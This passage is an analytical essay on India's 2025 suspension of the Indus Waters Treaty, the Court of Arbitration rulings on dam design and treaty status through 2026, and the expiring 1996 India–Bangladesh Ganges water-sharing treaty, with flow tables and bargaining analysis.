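Many Indians believe their country gave away too much. SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty*, an article on an Indian legal website, calls the terms generous and argues that they now hold back development. It says the design rules leave so much to engineering judgement that Pakistan can challenge every plant India plans on the western rivers and cause long delays while losing nothing itself.

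The complaint about hydropower is stronger than the complaint about the amount of water. India's own plan would have given Pakistan 90 of the 119 million acre-feet of usable water, about three-quarters, so India was not seeking anything close to half. India bargained hard for hydropower, and it accepted rules detailed enough to prompt objections but too loosely worded to settle them.

Pakistan complains that it lost three rivers. Its government told the Bank in 1954 that the division involved "great sacrifices". Three years later, Mueenuddin wrote that freedom from Indian interference on the western rivers was the only consolation Pakistan could expect, and that India's hydropower plans would take that freedom away. Bank staff noted in 1956 that Pakistan could maintain its standard of living as its population grew, but could not raise it by the 6 per cent its planners intended.

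Pakistan received replacement supplies for its existing canals, and its new reservoirs strengthened its position. Before the treaty, its irrigation depended on the natural rise and fall of the rivers. According to the Court of Arbitration, the Mangla and Tarbela dams now allow it to store high flows and make up for low ones for a period of weeks. A short interruption by India would therefore do less damage than the closure of 1948, if the reservoirs held enough water when it began. They are lowest in drought years and after the heavy releases at the start of the irrigation season, and silt is gradually reducing their capacity.

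## India's suspension of the Indus treaty and the court rulings, 2016 to 2026

In 1978, India and Pakistan settled an early dispute over the treaty's design rules without outside help when India agreed to reduce the planned height of the Salal dam on the Chenab and block the outlets near its base. Silt has since filled most of the reservoir, which gave Indian engineers a reason to keep low outlets in later dams. From 2005, the two countries took their disputes over new dams to outside experts and tribunals, and in April 2025 India suspended the treaty.

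### How a dam's design gives control of a river

The table describes a hydroelectric dam from the top down, with the reason each part matters to the state downstream.

| Part of the dam | Purpose | Why it matters downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Freeboard, the dry wall above the highest planned water level | Keeps waves and floods from spilling over | Too much of it would let the operator store extra water later |
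| Pondage, the layer of water the plant uses from day to day | Lets the turbines run when people need electricity | The operator can hold this water back or release it at will |
| Turbine intake, below the pondage | Leads water to the turbines | A lower intake lets the operator use a deeper layer |
| Spillway gates | Pass floodwater | The lower the gates, the more stored water they can release at once |
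| Dead storage, the water beneath the pondage, and any low outlets | The outlets flush out silt | Emptying this water sends a surge downstream, and refilling it cuts the flow |

Pakistan puts the pondage at Baglihar, an Indian plant on the Chenab, at 37.5 million cubic metres. If a river is running at 200 cubic metres a second in winter, an operator who held back all of it would fill that space in 52 hours. At a summer flow of 2,000, filling would take about five hours. Dead storage can be much larger than pondage. If a reservoir with this pondage had ten times as much dead storage, and the operator emptied both through low outlets, refilling them at the same winter flow would take almost 24 days.

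The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) records Pakistan's fears that farmers will lose irrigation water while India fills a reservoir, that a sudden release will flood the land below, and that a mass of flushed silt will damage rivers and canals. The gates that flush silt can also release water suddenly, so an inspector cannot tell from the design how the operator intends to use them.

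### Baglihar and Kishenganga

Pakistan first took a dispute to a Neutral Expert in 2005, over the Baglihar dam. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, who ruled in 2007 that India had to lower the top of the dam and raise the turbine intakes but could keep the gated spillway. He read the treaty in light of sound modern practice, which he thought required that an operator be able to flush silt.

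The next case concerned a tributary of the Jhelum that India calls the Kishenganga and Pakistan calls the Neelum. India planned to divert water from it through a tunnel, generate 330 megawatts of electricity, and release the water into another tributary of the Jhelum. All of it would still reach Pakistan, but some would bypass a hydroelectric plant that Pakistan was building on the Neelum. Pakistan took the dispute to a Court of Arbitration in 2010. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, served as its secretariat.

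In February 2013, the court ruled that the treaty allowed the diversion. India had firmly committed to its project before Pakistan committed to its own, so Pakistan had no earlier use to protect. But the court required India to leave some water in the river, and in December it set the minimum at 9 cubic metres a second, or the whole natural flow when the river carried less.

The court disagreed with Lafitte on silt. It held that the treaty forbids operators of new run-of-river plants from drawing a reservoir down into its dead storage, except in an unforeseen emergency. India would have to manage silt in other ways. The court left Lafitte's decision on Baglihar in place, so an engineer had now ruled in India's favour on flushing and a mainly legal tribunal had ruled in Pakistan's.

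### Two proceedings over the same dams

The present case concerns the design of the Kishenganga plant and of Ratle, an 850-megawatt plant that India is building on the Chenab. Pakistan objects to Ratle's pondage, spillway, turbine intake and freeboard. It asked for a Neutral Expert in 2015, then withdrew that request and asked for a Court of Arbitration on 19 August 2016. On 4 October, India asked for a Neutral Expert to decide questions that the court later called essentially identical to some of Pakistan's.

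The World Bank, which helps to appoint both bodies, stopped both processes that December because they might reach contradictory decisions. It waited almost six years for the two governments to agree on one forum. In October 2022, it appointed Michel Lino, a French engineer, as Neutral Expert, and the court was also ready to start. India took part in Lino's proceedings but boycotted the court and refused to name the two members it was entitled to choose, so the court has five members instead of seven.

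India objects that the treaty requires the parties to follow its steps for settling disputes in order. The two commissioners examine a question first. If they cannot agree and it is technical, it goes to a Neutral Expert, and a court hears it only if the expert finds that it lies outside his role. On this reading, Pakistan skipped a step by abandoning its own request for an expert, and the World Bank broke the treaty by setting up a court to hear questions that an expert was about to decide. India has said since 2022 that the court does not lawfully exist.

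The court heard this objection first, relying on a letter India had sent to the World Bank. In July 2023, it held unanimously that it could hear the whole case. Pakistan had filed its request before India filed one, and the court saw a strong presumption that a later event, such as an expert's appointment, does not remove a case from a tribunal that already has it. The court also relied on a treaty clause that lets a Court of Arbitration decide all questions about its own competence. India had consented to that clause by ratifying the treaty in 1960, and neither state could later decide the court's competence alone.

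This answer won't persuade anyone who thinks the court never came into being, since a body that does not exist cannot rule on its own existence. But under India's position, either state could defeat a court by refusing to recognise it, which would make compulsory arbitration optional. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) makes a broader claim than India needs, stating that awards bind only when both parties agree to how the tribunal was formed. The treaty has no such condition. Either state can request a court on its own, and the court's award is "final and binding" on both.

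India's practical worry was more convincing, and the World Bank had shared it. So far, the court and Lino have avoided conflicting decisions by dividing the work. The court has interpreted the treaty in general terms, while Lino examines the two plants. In January 2025, he confirmed that India's questions fell within his role and said that the court's questions were "at a higher level" and would not fully answer his own.

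### India asks for new terms

On 25 January 2023, two days before the court's first meeting, India gave Pakistan formal notice that it wanted to modify the treaty. It sent a broader notice in August 2024. India cited population growth, its need for clean energy, and terrorism in Kashmir. SCC Online describes the notices as the background to the suspension.

The treaty gave India little leverage to renegotiate it. Its terms continue until both states ratify new ones, so if talks failed, Pakistan would keep the existing treaty, which suited it better than anything India was likely to offer. Pakistan said it was willing to listen to India's concerns, but no negotiations followed. India could improve its position only by making Pakistan less sure of keeping the existing treaty.

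### The abeyance of April 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting the attackers, which Pakistan denied. The next day, India announced that it would hold the Indus treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up supporting cross-border terrorism.

In its letter to Pakistan on 24 April, India gave other reasons. It first cited its requests to modify the treaty, which it had based on changes in population and energy needs. It then accused Pakistan of sustained terrorism and said the resulting "security uncertainties" prevented India from fully using its rights on the western rivers. Finally, it accused Pakistan of breaching the treaty by refusing to negotiate. In May, Indian officials added that Pakistan had obstructed India's projects by challenging them one after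 another.

Pakistan replied on 8 May that abeyance is not a term of international law and that the treaty remained in force. If India believed Pakistan had broken it, India could bring a claim under the treaty's own procedures. Pakistan told the court that India was using the attack to force a renegotiation. India's letter gives this claim some support, because it puts the request for new terms before the complaint about terrorism.

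Suspending a water treaty over terrorism is a form of issue linkage, though it threatens a loss instead of offering a gain. India's demand that Pakistan stop supporting terrorism is hard to meet. Pakistan denies sponsoring terrorism, so promising to stop would amount to a confession, and India alone would judge whether the promise was credible. In June 2025, India's home minister, Amit Shah, told the *Times of India* that India would never restore the treaty and would take the water to Rajasthan by canal. If that is India's policy, Pakistan could not get the treaty restored by acting against terrorism.

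India stopped supplying the river data the treaty requires and stopped telling Pakistan about changes to the construction schedule at Ratle. The Permanent Indus Commission had already lapsed in practice, having last met in May 2022. When floods threatened in August 2025, India sent warnings through its embassy in Islamabad instead of through the commission. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026), by a Pakistani academic, describes the treaty as legally in force but "increasingly dysfunctional in practice".

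Pakistan's National Security Committee, made up of civilian and military leaders, responded on 24 April 2025 that Pakistan would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. The two countries exchanged military strikes from 6 to 10 May 2025, but over the Pahalgam attack, not water. The broadcaster DW reported in September 2026 that Pakistani officials had since repeated their warnings. Pakistan tied its threat to diversion, which India could not yet carry out on a large scale, so India could suspend the treaty without testing whether Pakistan would act on the threat.

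### Can a suspended treaty still have a court?

The court's powers come from the treaty, so India's suspension raised the question of whether the court could continue its proceedings. In May 2025, it asked both states for their views, and only Pakistan replied. On 27 June, the court ruled unanimously that it could continue.

The court started from the treaty's terms on duration, which do not allow one state to suspend it alone. The treaty is also meant to settle every dispute about its meaning, and it could not do so if a state could stop a case by making an announcement. The court then turned to customary international law, the rules that bind states through their general practice. Under that law, a tribunal's jurisdiction depends on the situation when the case began, here August 2016, and later events do not remove it.

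The court found a precedent in a 1972 case between the same two countries. India had argued before the International Court of Justice that an international aviation body could not hear Pakistan's complaint because India had suspended the aviation treaties involved. The judges disagreed, writing that if a state could escape a court by declaring a treaty suspended, the "means of defeating jurisdictional clauses would never be wanting".

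The same reasoning applied to Lino's proceedings, even though India had started them, because the party that brings a case cannot end it alone once it is under way. The court left open what India meant by abeyance and whether any legal ground might justify it, since it did not need to decide either question to establish that it could continue.

### How much water may India hold back?

On 8 August 2025, the court issued its award on interpreting the design rules, with a partial dissent. The court started from India's duty to let the western rivers flow for Pakistan's unrestricted use. Because hydropower is an exception to that duty, the court read the permission for it narrowly. India has to follow the design rules as written, even where engineers would consider another design better. The court thus rejected the approach Lafitte took at Baglihar, where he had used modern practice to guide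 his reading of the text.

The court applied this principle to low outlets, gated spillways, turbine intakes and freeboard. It also held that its interpretations of the treaty bind later Neutral Experts, whose decisions bind the parties only on the matter decided. Lino therefore has to judge Kishenganga and Ratle by the court's reading, although India recognises him and rejects the court.

The court had to issue a further award on pondage, on 15 May 2026. The treaty allows twice the pondage that a plant needs for firm power, but that need depends on the size of the turbines and when they run. Suppose a river carries 100 cubic metres a second at its lowest average flow. Turbines that use that much can run all day without pondage, but turbines that use 400 can run for only six hours a day, so the reservoir has to store the river's flow for the other eighteen. That takes about 6.5 million cubic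 metres of pondage, so the treaty would allow about 13 million.

A designer could nearly double the permitted pondage by assuming an unusual release timetable, even one that did not match demand for electricity. The treaty limits daily releases to between 30 and 130 per cent of inflow. If the plant released the minimum for just over two days and the maximum for the rest of the week, it would need to store about 12.7 million cubic metres, and the permitted pondage would be about 25 million.

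According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), the court requires India to base its calculation of maximum pondage on a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" forecast of the plant's capacity and the demand it will serve. If the plant runs at times of peak demand and spreads its output across the week to match customers' actual needs, the forecast is presumed to comply. India must justify any other timetable with data. Keeping within the treaty's daily and weekly release limits is not enough. The calculation must also allow for any minimum flow needed to prevent significant environmental harm in Pakistan.

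The unanimous decision still allows India to build plants that meet peak demand, which is the normal reason for having pondage. The Express Tribune's *Arbitration court upholds Pakistan's stance on Indus Waters Treaty* reported that India's foreign ministry called the court's proceedings and awards "null and void".

### The ruling on the suspension

Before the pondage award, Pakistan had also asked the court to rule on the treaty's status and, in March 2026, to restrict construction at Ratle. The court heard both requests from 26 to 28 April. India did not respond to the court's invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). The court therefore reconstructed India's arguments from its letters and public statements, and on 31 August it unanimously rejected all of them.

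The court first settled the question it had avoided in 2025. It ruled that India's abeyance could only mean that India had suspended or ended the treaty on its own (Ziegler, 2026, *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*). Since the treaty's text allows neither, India needed a justification from general international law. ThePrint describes in detail the grounds the court considered.

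India had called the suspension a sovereign decision. The court answered that no rule lets a state leave a treaty because it is sovereign, and that states must perform the treaties they make. Even Harmon, in his argument about the Rio Grande, accepted that a state could limit its sovereignty by consent, as India did when it signed the treaty in 1960.

Several of India's complaints amounted to a claim of material breach, which allows a state to suspend a treaty when the other side violates a provision essential to its purpose. The court found that Pakistan had no duty to negotiate amendments, so declining to do so could not be a breach. In any case, the governments' letters showed that Pakistan was willing to discuss adjustments. Pakistan also had not broken the treaty by objecting to Indian dams and starting proceedings, because the treaty gives it the right to do both. India had not accused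 Pakistan of abusing the procedures.

The court held that the most serious accusation, terrorism, would not be a material breach of the treaty even if true, because the treaty deals only with the use of the rivers. India had also claimed that insecurity prevented it from using its rights. The court found no evidence of this and noted that India had built many plants on the western rivers and was building more.

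An article on the website of the Embassy of India, Thimphu (2026) defends the suspension on this point. It notes that neither country has joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codified these rules, and that the Indus treaty is older. It also argues that a state which violates a vital aspect of a treaty defeats its purpose and leaves the other side looking for a remedy. The first point is weak because much of the Convention, as the article accepts, restates customary law, which binds both countries. The second depends on the treaty's purpose. The preamble refers to goodwill and friendship, and India argues that terrorism destroyed both. But if a general loss of goodwill were enough to end the treaty, the 1965 war would have ended it.

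A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving a treaty, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, it affects something essential to their original consent, and it radically transforms the duties still to be performed. India cited population growth, energy needs, new dam technology, terrorism and climate change. The court held that none of them qualified, because each was foreseeable, was not central to the 1960 agreement, or did not radically alter India's obligations. Climate change may well make the treaty work badly as flows shift, which is a good reason to renegotiate, but it does not relieve India of its duties in the meantime.

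The court rejected armed conflict as a ground for suspension, finding that no such conflict existed at the time and that a treaty of this type would continue to operate during one. The Indus treaty had already operated through several armed conflicts.

The last possible defence was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. India never invoked it, although it fitted the accusation better than material breach did. A countermeasure can respond to a violation of any international obligation, so India would not have had to show that terrorism breached a water treaty. But it would have had to prove Pakistan's responsibility and keep its response proportionate and reversible. The court held that the suspension did not meet the conditions for a countermeasure because it would impair India's human rights obligations, prevent the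 two countries from resuming performance of the treaty, and disable its dispute procedures.

India's absence somewhat weakens the ruling as a test of India's case, because nobody presented evidence or argued these points on its behalf. But the result does not depend much on the court's authority, since Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, had reached the same view of the text in May 2025, a day after meeting India's prime minister. He said that the treaty had no provision for suspension and that ending or replacing it required both countries to agree. *India, the Indus Waters Treaty and the Limits of Good Faith* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), an early legal commentary, argued that India's action "cannot be dismissed as a simple breach" but conceded that abeyance has no explicit place in treaty law.

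India rejected the award the same day. In a statement quoted by Arab News, its foreign ministry called the court's creation a "grave violation" of the treaty, which it said remained in abeyance. Many newspapers attributed the ruling to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, of which India is a member, but that organisation only administers the case. The court's authority comes from the Indus treaty, so India's membership has no bearing on the argument.

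### The order on Ratle

The court also ordered interim measures, which protect the parties' rights until a final decision. India planned to finish most of the concrete work at Ratle before Lino ruled on the design, and removing reinforced concrete afterwards would be extremely difficult and expensive. Pakistan had to show that its objections to the design were at least arguable, and the court found that they were.

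The court barred India from pouring concrete above specified levels in the dam wall and in the turbine intake. Both restrictions last until 90 days after Lino's final decision, which he expects to issue in July 2027. India must also tell the court, Lino and Pakistan about any change to its construction schedule.

The court refused two other requests from Pakistan because it considered them unnecessary, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). The first was to affirm that India was building at its own risk, meaning that India could not later cite the cost of alterations as a reason to keep an unlawful design. The second was to order India to return to full compliance until the court decided the treaty's status. The court decided that question the same day, finding that India was bound by the whole treaty, so an interim order no longer had a purpose.

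### What India can do to the water

For now, India's dams give it little control over the total flow, and none of these rulings changes what it can physically do. The western rivers averaged about 141 bcm a year in the decades before the treaty, or 386 million cubic metres a day. Baglihar's pondage is about a tenth of one average day's flow. To hold back a tenth of a year's flow, India would need as much storage as 375 such reservoirs, or about three times the total storage the treaty allows.

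However, India can already alter the timing of the flow. In May 2025, it began work to increase the capacity of the Salal and Baglihar reservoirs in Kashmir by flushing out silt. The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026) describes this as India's first tangible step outside the treaty. Pakistan's gauges on the Chenab recorded two large swings in the flow, one at the start of May and another from the end of the month into June, and sediment in the water rose sharply both times. Pakistan concluded that India had almost certainly emptied and refilled Baglihar, including some of its dead storage, and accused India of breaking the treaty's limits on daily releases.

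The measurements come from Pakistan, and the court recorded them without deciding whether they were correct. India did not answer a letter asking for an explanation. The rise in sediment fits the reported flushing, and emptying and refilling a reservoir produces swings of this kind. It is harder to tell whether India meant to hurt Pakistan or was only doing maintenance that the treaty had prevented. Pakistan complained again in December 2025 about abrupt changes in the Chenab. These episodes show that India can disturb the river for days at a time, but they are not evidence of a lasting fall in the amount of water reaching Pakistan.

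Even a disruption of a few days can matter, because the treaty secures water for 80 per cent of Pakistani farms. A gap in the supply does most damage when farmers are sowing and the rivers are low. Pakistan's large reservoirs are on the Jhelum and the Indus. Canals can carry some of their water east, but Pakistan has no comparable reservoir on the Chenab, where most of India's new plants are. Without Indian data, Pakistani engineers also have less time to adjust their canals or warn people of a flood.

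India would need works that do not yet exist to take the water away permanently. Its first storage plant on the western rivers, Pakal Dul on a tributary of the Chenab, would hold only about 0.1 MAF of the 3.6 MAF that the treaty permits. Reuters reported in May 2025 that India was considering enlarging the Ranbir canal, which takes irrigation water from the Chenab. The canal's capacity would rise from about 40 to 150 cubic metres a second. If the canal ran full all year, the added capacity would take about 3.5 bcm, which is 2.5 per cent of the western rivers' average flow but a much larger share of the Chenab's winter flow. A canal to Rajasthan would have to cross or tunnel through mountains and take many years to build.

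Each new dam or canal would leave India better off if there were no agreement. Delay helps the state that is building, as it did in the talks after 1948. A suspension also removes the notice period in which Pakistan could object to a design before work began. The court has ruled mostly in Pakistan's favour since 2023, but it cannot enforce its decisions.

Construction at Ratle will show how much the rulings affect what India builds. India has said that the court's decisions "will have no effect" on its projects. Lino's proceedings have continued, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Press Release* (2026) of 31 July announced terms for a modelling exercise, a fifth meeting and a revised timetable. India will find his decision harder to dismiss than the court's, because it asked for his appointment and defended his right to hear the case. If he rejects the design after India has finished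 the concrete work, India would have to rebuild part of the dam to comply. If he approves it, India could cite his decision against Pakistan only by relying on a treaty that it says is in abeyance.

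## The Ganges treaty between India and Bangladesh

India is upstream of Bangladesh on the Ganges. In 1996 the two countries agreed to a thirty-year treaty to share the river's dry-season flow, with no broker and no court. The treaty was due to expire on 12 December 2026, unlike the Indus treaty, which has no end date and which India had to suspend to escape its terms.

The Ganges crosses the Indian states of Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and West Bengal before it enters Bangladesh, where people call it the Padma. More than 50 million Bangladeshis live in its basin. They often have too much water during the summer monsoon, so the dispute is about the river's flow from January to May.

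### The Farakka Barrage

India built a 2.2-kilometre barrage at Farakka in West Bengal, less than 20 kilometres upstream of the border. A barrage is a low, gated dam that diverts a river without storing much of it. This one sends water down a canal into the Hooghly, a branch of the Ganges, to flush silt from the port of Kolkata. The canal can carry 40,000 cubic feet per second (cusecs), or about 1,130 cubic metres per second. In late April, when the river is lowest, the flow at Farakka averaged about 61,000 cusecs between 1949 and 1988, so a full canal would take about two-thirds of it.

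The canal opened in April 1975. An agreement covered its first weeks, and India then diverted water without any agreement through the dry seasons of 1976 and 1977. Bangladesh had little to bargain with. India's army had helped it win independence in 1971, and India is also upstream on the Brahmaputra, the other major river the two countries share.

Bangladesh took the dispute to the United Nations General Assembly in September 1976. Two months later, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the Cold War alliances, brokered a statement that let either side report back to the next session if talks stalled. At a UN water conference in March 1977, Bangladesh softened its tone and avoided mentioning the barrage. The Janata Party won India's election that month, and in April the two governments settled the hardest question by agreeing that Bangladesh would receive 34,500 of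 an expected 55,000 cusecs in the last ten days of April. In November they signed a five-year agreement covering the whole dry season.

### The guarantee of 1977 and its loss

The 1977 agreement guaranteed Bangladesh at least 80 per cent of its scheduled share even if the river ran lower than expected, according to *The Ganges Treaty at a Crossroads*, a commentary from the Bangladeshi research institute BIPSS. In late April, that meant at least 27,600 cusecs. If only 40,000 cusecs reached Farakka, India would have received 12,400, so India, as the upstream state, bore most of the risk of a drought.

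After the agreement expired in 1982, two memoranda of understanding continued the sharing until the end of the 1988 dry season. The two countries then had no agreement for eight years. India kept at least 20,000 cusecs flowing into its canal, and Bangladesh bore most of the shortage as farmers further up the river took more water. In The Straits Times' *Bangladesh presses India before Ganges water treaty expires* (2026), a Bangladeshi environmentalist recalls that at least three rivers almost dried up. One was the Gorai, which carries fresh water to the Sundarbans mangrove forest and helps keep out the sea. A large irrigation project also stopped working.

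Both countries changed governments in June 1996. Sheikh Hasina, whose party had long been close to India, became prime minister of Bangladesh, and H. D. Deve Gowda took office in India leading a coalition. Jyoti Basu, the chief minister of West Bengal, supported a deal and visited Dhaka shortly before the two prime ministers signed the treaty on 12 December.

The treaty, *Sharing of the Ganga/Ganges Waters at Farakka*, did not restore the 80 per cent guarantee. If the flow falls below 50,000 cusecs, the governments must consult immediately, but the treaty does not specify how much water Bangladesh should then receive. If the two sides cannot agree on changes after a periodic review, Bangladesh must receive at least 90 per cent of its share under the sharing formula, an amount that falls as the river's flow falls.

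### How the treaty divides the water

The formula applies to each of fifteen periods of about ten days between 1 January and 31 May. The countries share flows of up to 70,000 cusecs equally. When the flow is between 70,000 and 75,000 cusecs, Bangladesh gets 35,000 and India gets the rest. Above 75,000, India gets 40,000 and Bangladesh gets the rest.

A special rule covers the six driest ten-day periods, from 11 March to 10 May. The two countries take turns receiving a guaranteed 35,000 cusecs, for three periods each. Bangladesh's turns begin on 11 March, 1 April and 21 April. The table gives the results for three flows, and what would be left for Bangladesh if there were no treaty and India filled its canal.

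| Flow at Farakka (cusecs) | Ordinary period: India / Bangladesh | Bangladesh's guaranteed turn: India / Bangladesh | India's guaranteed turn: India / Bangladesh | Left for Bangladesh if India fills the canal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 30,000 / 30,000 | 25,000 / 35,000 | 35,000 / 25,000 | 20,000 |
| 72,000 | 37,000 / 35,000 | 37,000 / 35,000 | 37,000 / 35,000 | 32,000 |
| 90,000 | 40,000 / 50,000 | 40,000 / 50,000 | 40,000 / 50,000 | 50,000 |

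When the Ganges flows at 90,000 cusecs at Farakka, the treaty does not reduce the water India can divert, because India's canal cannot carry more than 40,000. India gives up 3,000 cusecs when the flow is 72,000, and between 5,000 and 15,000 when it is 60,000. Bangladesh therefore benefits mostly in the few weeks when the river is lowest.

The guarantees also make the flow less steady. At a flow of 50,000 cusecs, Bangladesh would receive 35,000 for ten days and 15,000 for the next ten. An equal split would give it 25,000 throughout, which is worth more when water has diminishing returns. In *A critical review of the Ganges Water Sharing arrangement*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2019) found that the alternating guarantees often caused very low flows and recommended removing them.

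Whether Bangladesh did better under the 1977 agreement or the 1996 treaty depends on how much water is in the river. *The Ganges Water Treaty of 1996* (2022) points out that Bangladesh's share in the leanest weeks fell from 60 to 50 per cent but that its scheduled volume rose, because the later treaty assumed a larger flow. Bangladesh gets the extra volume only if the river carries enough water. With 55,000 cusecs at Farakka, the 1977 schedule gave Bangladesh 34,500 in late April. The 1996 rules give it 35,000 when it is Bangladesh's turn to receive the guaranteed amount and 20,000 when it is India's, an average of 27,500.

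### What reached Bangladesh

The treaty's schedule uses average flows from 1949 to 1988, but *The Ganges water-sharing treaty* (Mirza, 2002) found that the dry-season flow at Farakka had declined since 1975 as upstream use increased. The treaty commits India only to making "every effort" to protect the flow reaching the barrage. It sets no limit on how much water Uttar Pradesh and Bihar may take.

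India treats data on shared rivers as a matter of national security, which makes its compliance hard to check. The geographer Kimberley Thomas obtained twenty years of figures for releases at Farakka and summarised her results in Dialogue Earth's *Is India sharing the Ganga's water fairly?* On average, India released more than the treaty required over the dry season. But between 2008 and 2017, it released less than required in 17 of Bangladesh's 30 guaranteed turns. Eight of those shortfalls exceeded the 10 per cent margin of error that Thomas allows, ranging from 12 to 38 per cent. A 38 per cent shortfall leaves about 21,700 cusecs instead of 35,000.

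Rahman and colleagues used measurements from the Hardinge Bridge, inside Bangladesh. Between 1997 and 2016, the flow there was below the guaranteed amount in 39 of Bangladesh's 60 turns. ISAS (2022), a research institute in Singapore, reports that it was also lower than the reported release from Farakka in 94 of the 300 periods. Water can be lost or miscounted between the two places, so a low reading at the bridge is weaker evidence against India than a low release at the barrage. Even so, both studies found that Bangladesh received less than its guaranteed amount more than half the time in the years they cover, and ISAS reports that failures were frequent between 2008 and 2011.

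India can therefore correctly point to a good seasonal average while Bangladesh correctly complains of a broken promise. Farmers in Bangladesh irrigate their dry-season rice, which makes up more than half of the country's rice production, partly from streams fed by the Ganges. The average matters less to them because surplus water in January does not help a crop in April.

### Why India limited its withdrawals

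India has kept to much of the treaty, although Bangladesh could not force or pay it to do so. The political scientist Paul Williams tried to explain such restraint in a chapter of *The Political Economy of International Environmental Cooperation* (Rich, Bobenrieth and colleagues, 1997). He compared five disputes between a strong upstream state and a weaker neighbour, and looked for the causes inside the upstream state.

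Both norms and material interests may lead an upstream state to compromise. Citizens of a democracy that settles its own water disputes by compromise may find it awkward to refuse compromise to a neighbour, especially if a neutral body might recognise the neighbour's claim. A diversion may also hurt other water users in the upstream state, who then become allies of the downstream state. On the Rio Grande, for example, the same diversions hurt farmers in both Texas and Mexico.

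Williams attributes the 1977 agreement to diplomatic pressure on India. Bangladesh's appeal to the UN embarrassed the Indian government, which insisted on settling disputes with its neighbours bilaterally, and Bangladesh's milder tone in 1977 made India look like the obstacle. India had almost no material reason to agree, since most Indian users draw their water above Farakka and gained nothing from limits on the canal.

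The agreement carried little domestic political risk for the government. Officials in West Bengal complained that only their canal lost water, while Uttar Pradesh and Bihar secretly took 20,000 to 30,000 cusecs upstream. The Janata Party had just won 137 of the 139 seats in those two states and only 16 of 42 in West Bengal. The central government could therefore give water to Bangladesh at Farakka without taking any from the voters it depended on most.

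In return for sharing the Ganges, India hoped to dig a canal across Bangladesh to bring in water from the Brahmaputra. It treated the sharing agreements as temporary while the two sides looked for ways to increase the supply. Bangladesh rejected the canal as an infringement of its sovereignty, and when its position hardened in the late 1980s, India let the arrangement lapse. India also wanted transit across Bangladesh to its isolated northeastern states, but Bangladesh publicly refused to trade transit for water.

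Williams's account fits the contrast between 1977 and the years after 1988 well, since the military balance was much the same in both periods. But he inferred the strength of India's norms largely from how the two governments behaved, which makes the theory hard to refute. India could also have responded to the UN as it did because it wanted to keep outsiders out of South Asian disputes, not because it cared about fairness. And in a paper prepared for a June 1996 workshop, he judged both causes to be weak from 1989 onwards, yet India signed the new treaty six months after the workshop.

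Changes of government explain the timing better. Both agreements followed within nine months of a new government taking office in Delhi, and Dhaka also had a new government in 1996. New leaders can concede what their predecessors refused without admitting a mistake. Two cases are too few to establish this as a cause, but they fit Williams's advice that Bangladesh should stop condemning the barrage and seek an ally in West Bengal. India gives up only a modest amount of water, which helps to explain why it accepted a thirty-year commitment. At the average flows in the treaty's schedule, India can fill its canal in seven of the fifteen periods, and it gives up at most about 14,000 cusecs, in late April.

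### The approach to December 2026

Relations were much worse as the treaty neared its end. Hasina fled to India in August 2024 after a mass uprising, and a Bangladeshi court later sentenced her to death in her absence for crimes against humanity. Bangladesh has asked India to extradite her. Tarique Rahman became prime minister after elections in February 2026. By mid-November he had not made a planned state visit to India, partly because his government wanted progress on the extradition first, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ganges treaty expiry tests a fragile bilateral relationship*.

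Outlook India's *India-Bangladesh Ganga Water Treaty 2026* reported on 7 December that Bangladesh had written to India four times asking for formal negotiations and received no reply. Bangladesh wanted the 1977 guarantee restored and terms that accounted for climate change and the dams India had built upstream since 1996. Its officials disagreed about whether to renew the existing treaty or replace it.

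India publicly answered that rivers should be discussed in the Joint Rivers Commission, which the two countries set up in 1972. The commission held technical talks in May 2026, but its last confirmed ministerial meeting was in 2022, the first in twelve years. Bangladesh replied that the commission could host talks but could not conclude a binding treaty. By insisting on this forum, India could say it was willing to talk without starting to negotiate a new text.

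*Delhi corners Dhaka with water diplomacy* (Choubey, 2026) reports a more deliberate plan, described by unnamed Indian officials. India would let the treaty expire, keep releasing the same volumes for now as a sign of goodwill, and then seek better terms. It wanted at least 5,000 cusecs more in the lean season for Kolkata's port and to keep salt water out of its part of the Sundarbans. An extra 5,000 would raise its guaranteed 35,000 to 40,000, enough to fill the canal. If the river carried 60,000 cusecs, Bangladesh would then receive 20,000 in India's turns, the same as if India filled the canal without a treaty.

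West Bengal and Bihar had both complained that the treaty harmed them, and their officials attended a meeting in Delhi on how to obtain more water. In 2024 West Bengal set out its needs for industry and drinking water after 2026, The India Forum reports. A farmer near the barrage told the news agency AFP that all the local farmers opposed renewal, according to Geo News' *India-Bangladesh water treaty vital to millions nears expiry* (2026). West Bengal can also obstruct an agreement. In 2011 its chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, boycotted the signing of one on the Teesta, another shared river, and the two countries have still not concluded it.

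On 9 December 2026, three days before the treaty was due to expire, the two governments had made little progress, according to *India, Bangladesh face fresh diplomatic challenge as water treaty set to expire* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. They had announced neither a renewal nor an extension. The treaty can continue only by mutual consent, so it would lapse without a last-minute agreement. Analysts who spoke to Billah (2026) of the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 thought a memorandum of understanding was the most realistic interim step, as in the 1980s.

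Bangladesh's junior foreign minister, Humaiun Kobir, said that talks could continue after the deadline and that mediation and arbitration remained possible. But the treaty sends disputes first to a joint committee, then to the commission and finally to the two governments, with no outside body at any stage. Arbitration under the treaty would therefore need India's consent.

### What an end date does to bargaining

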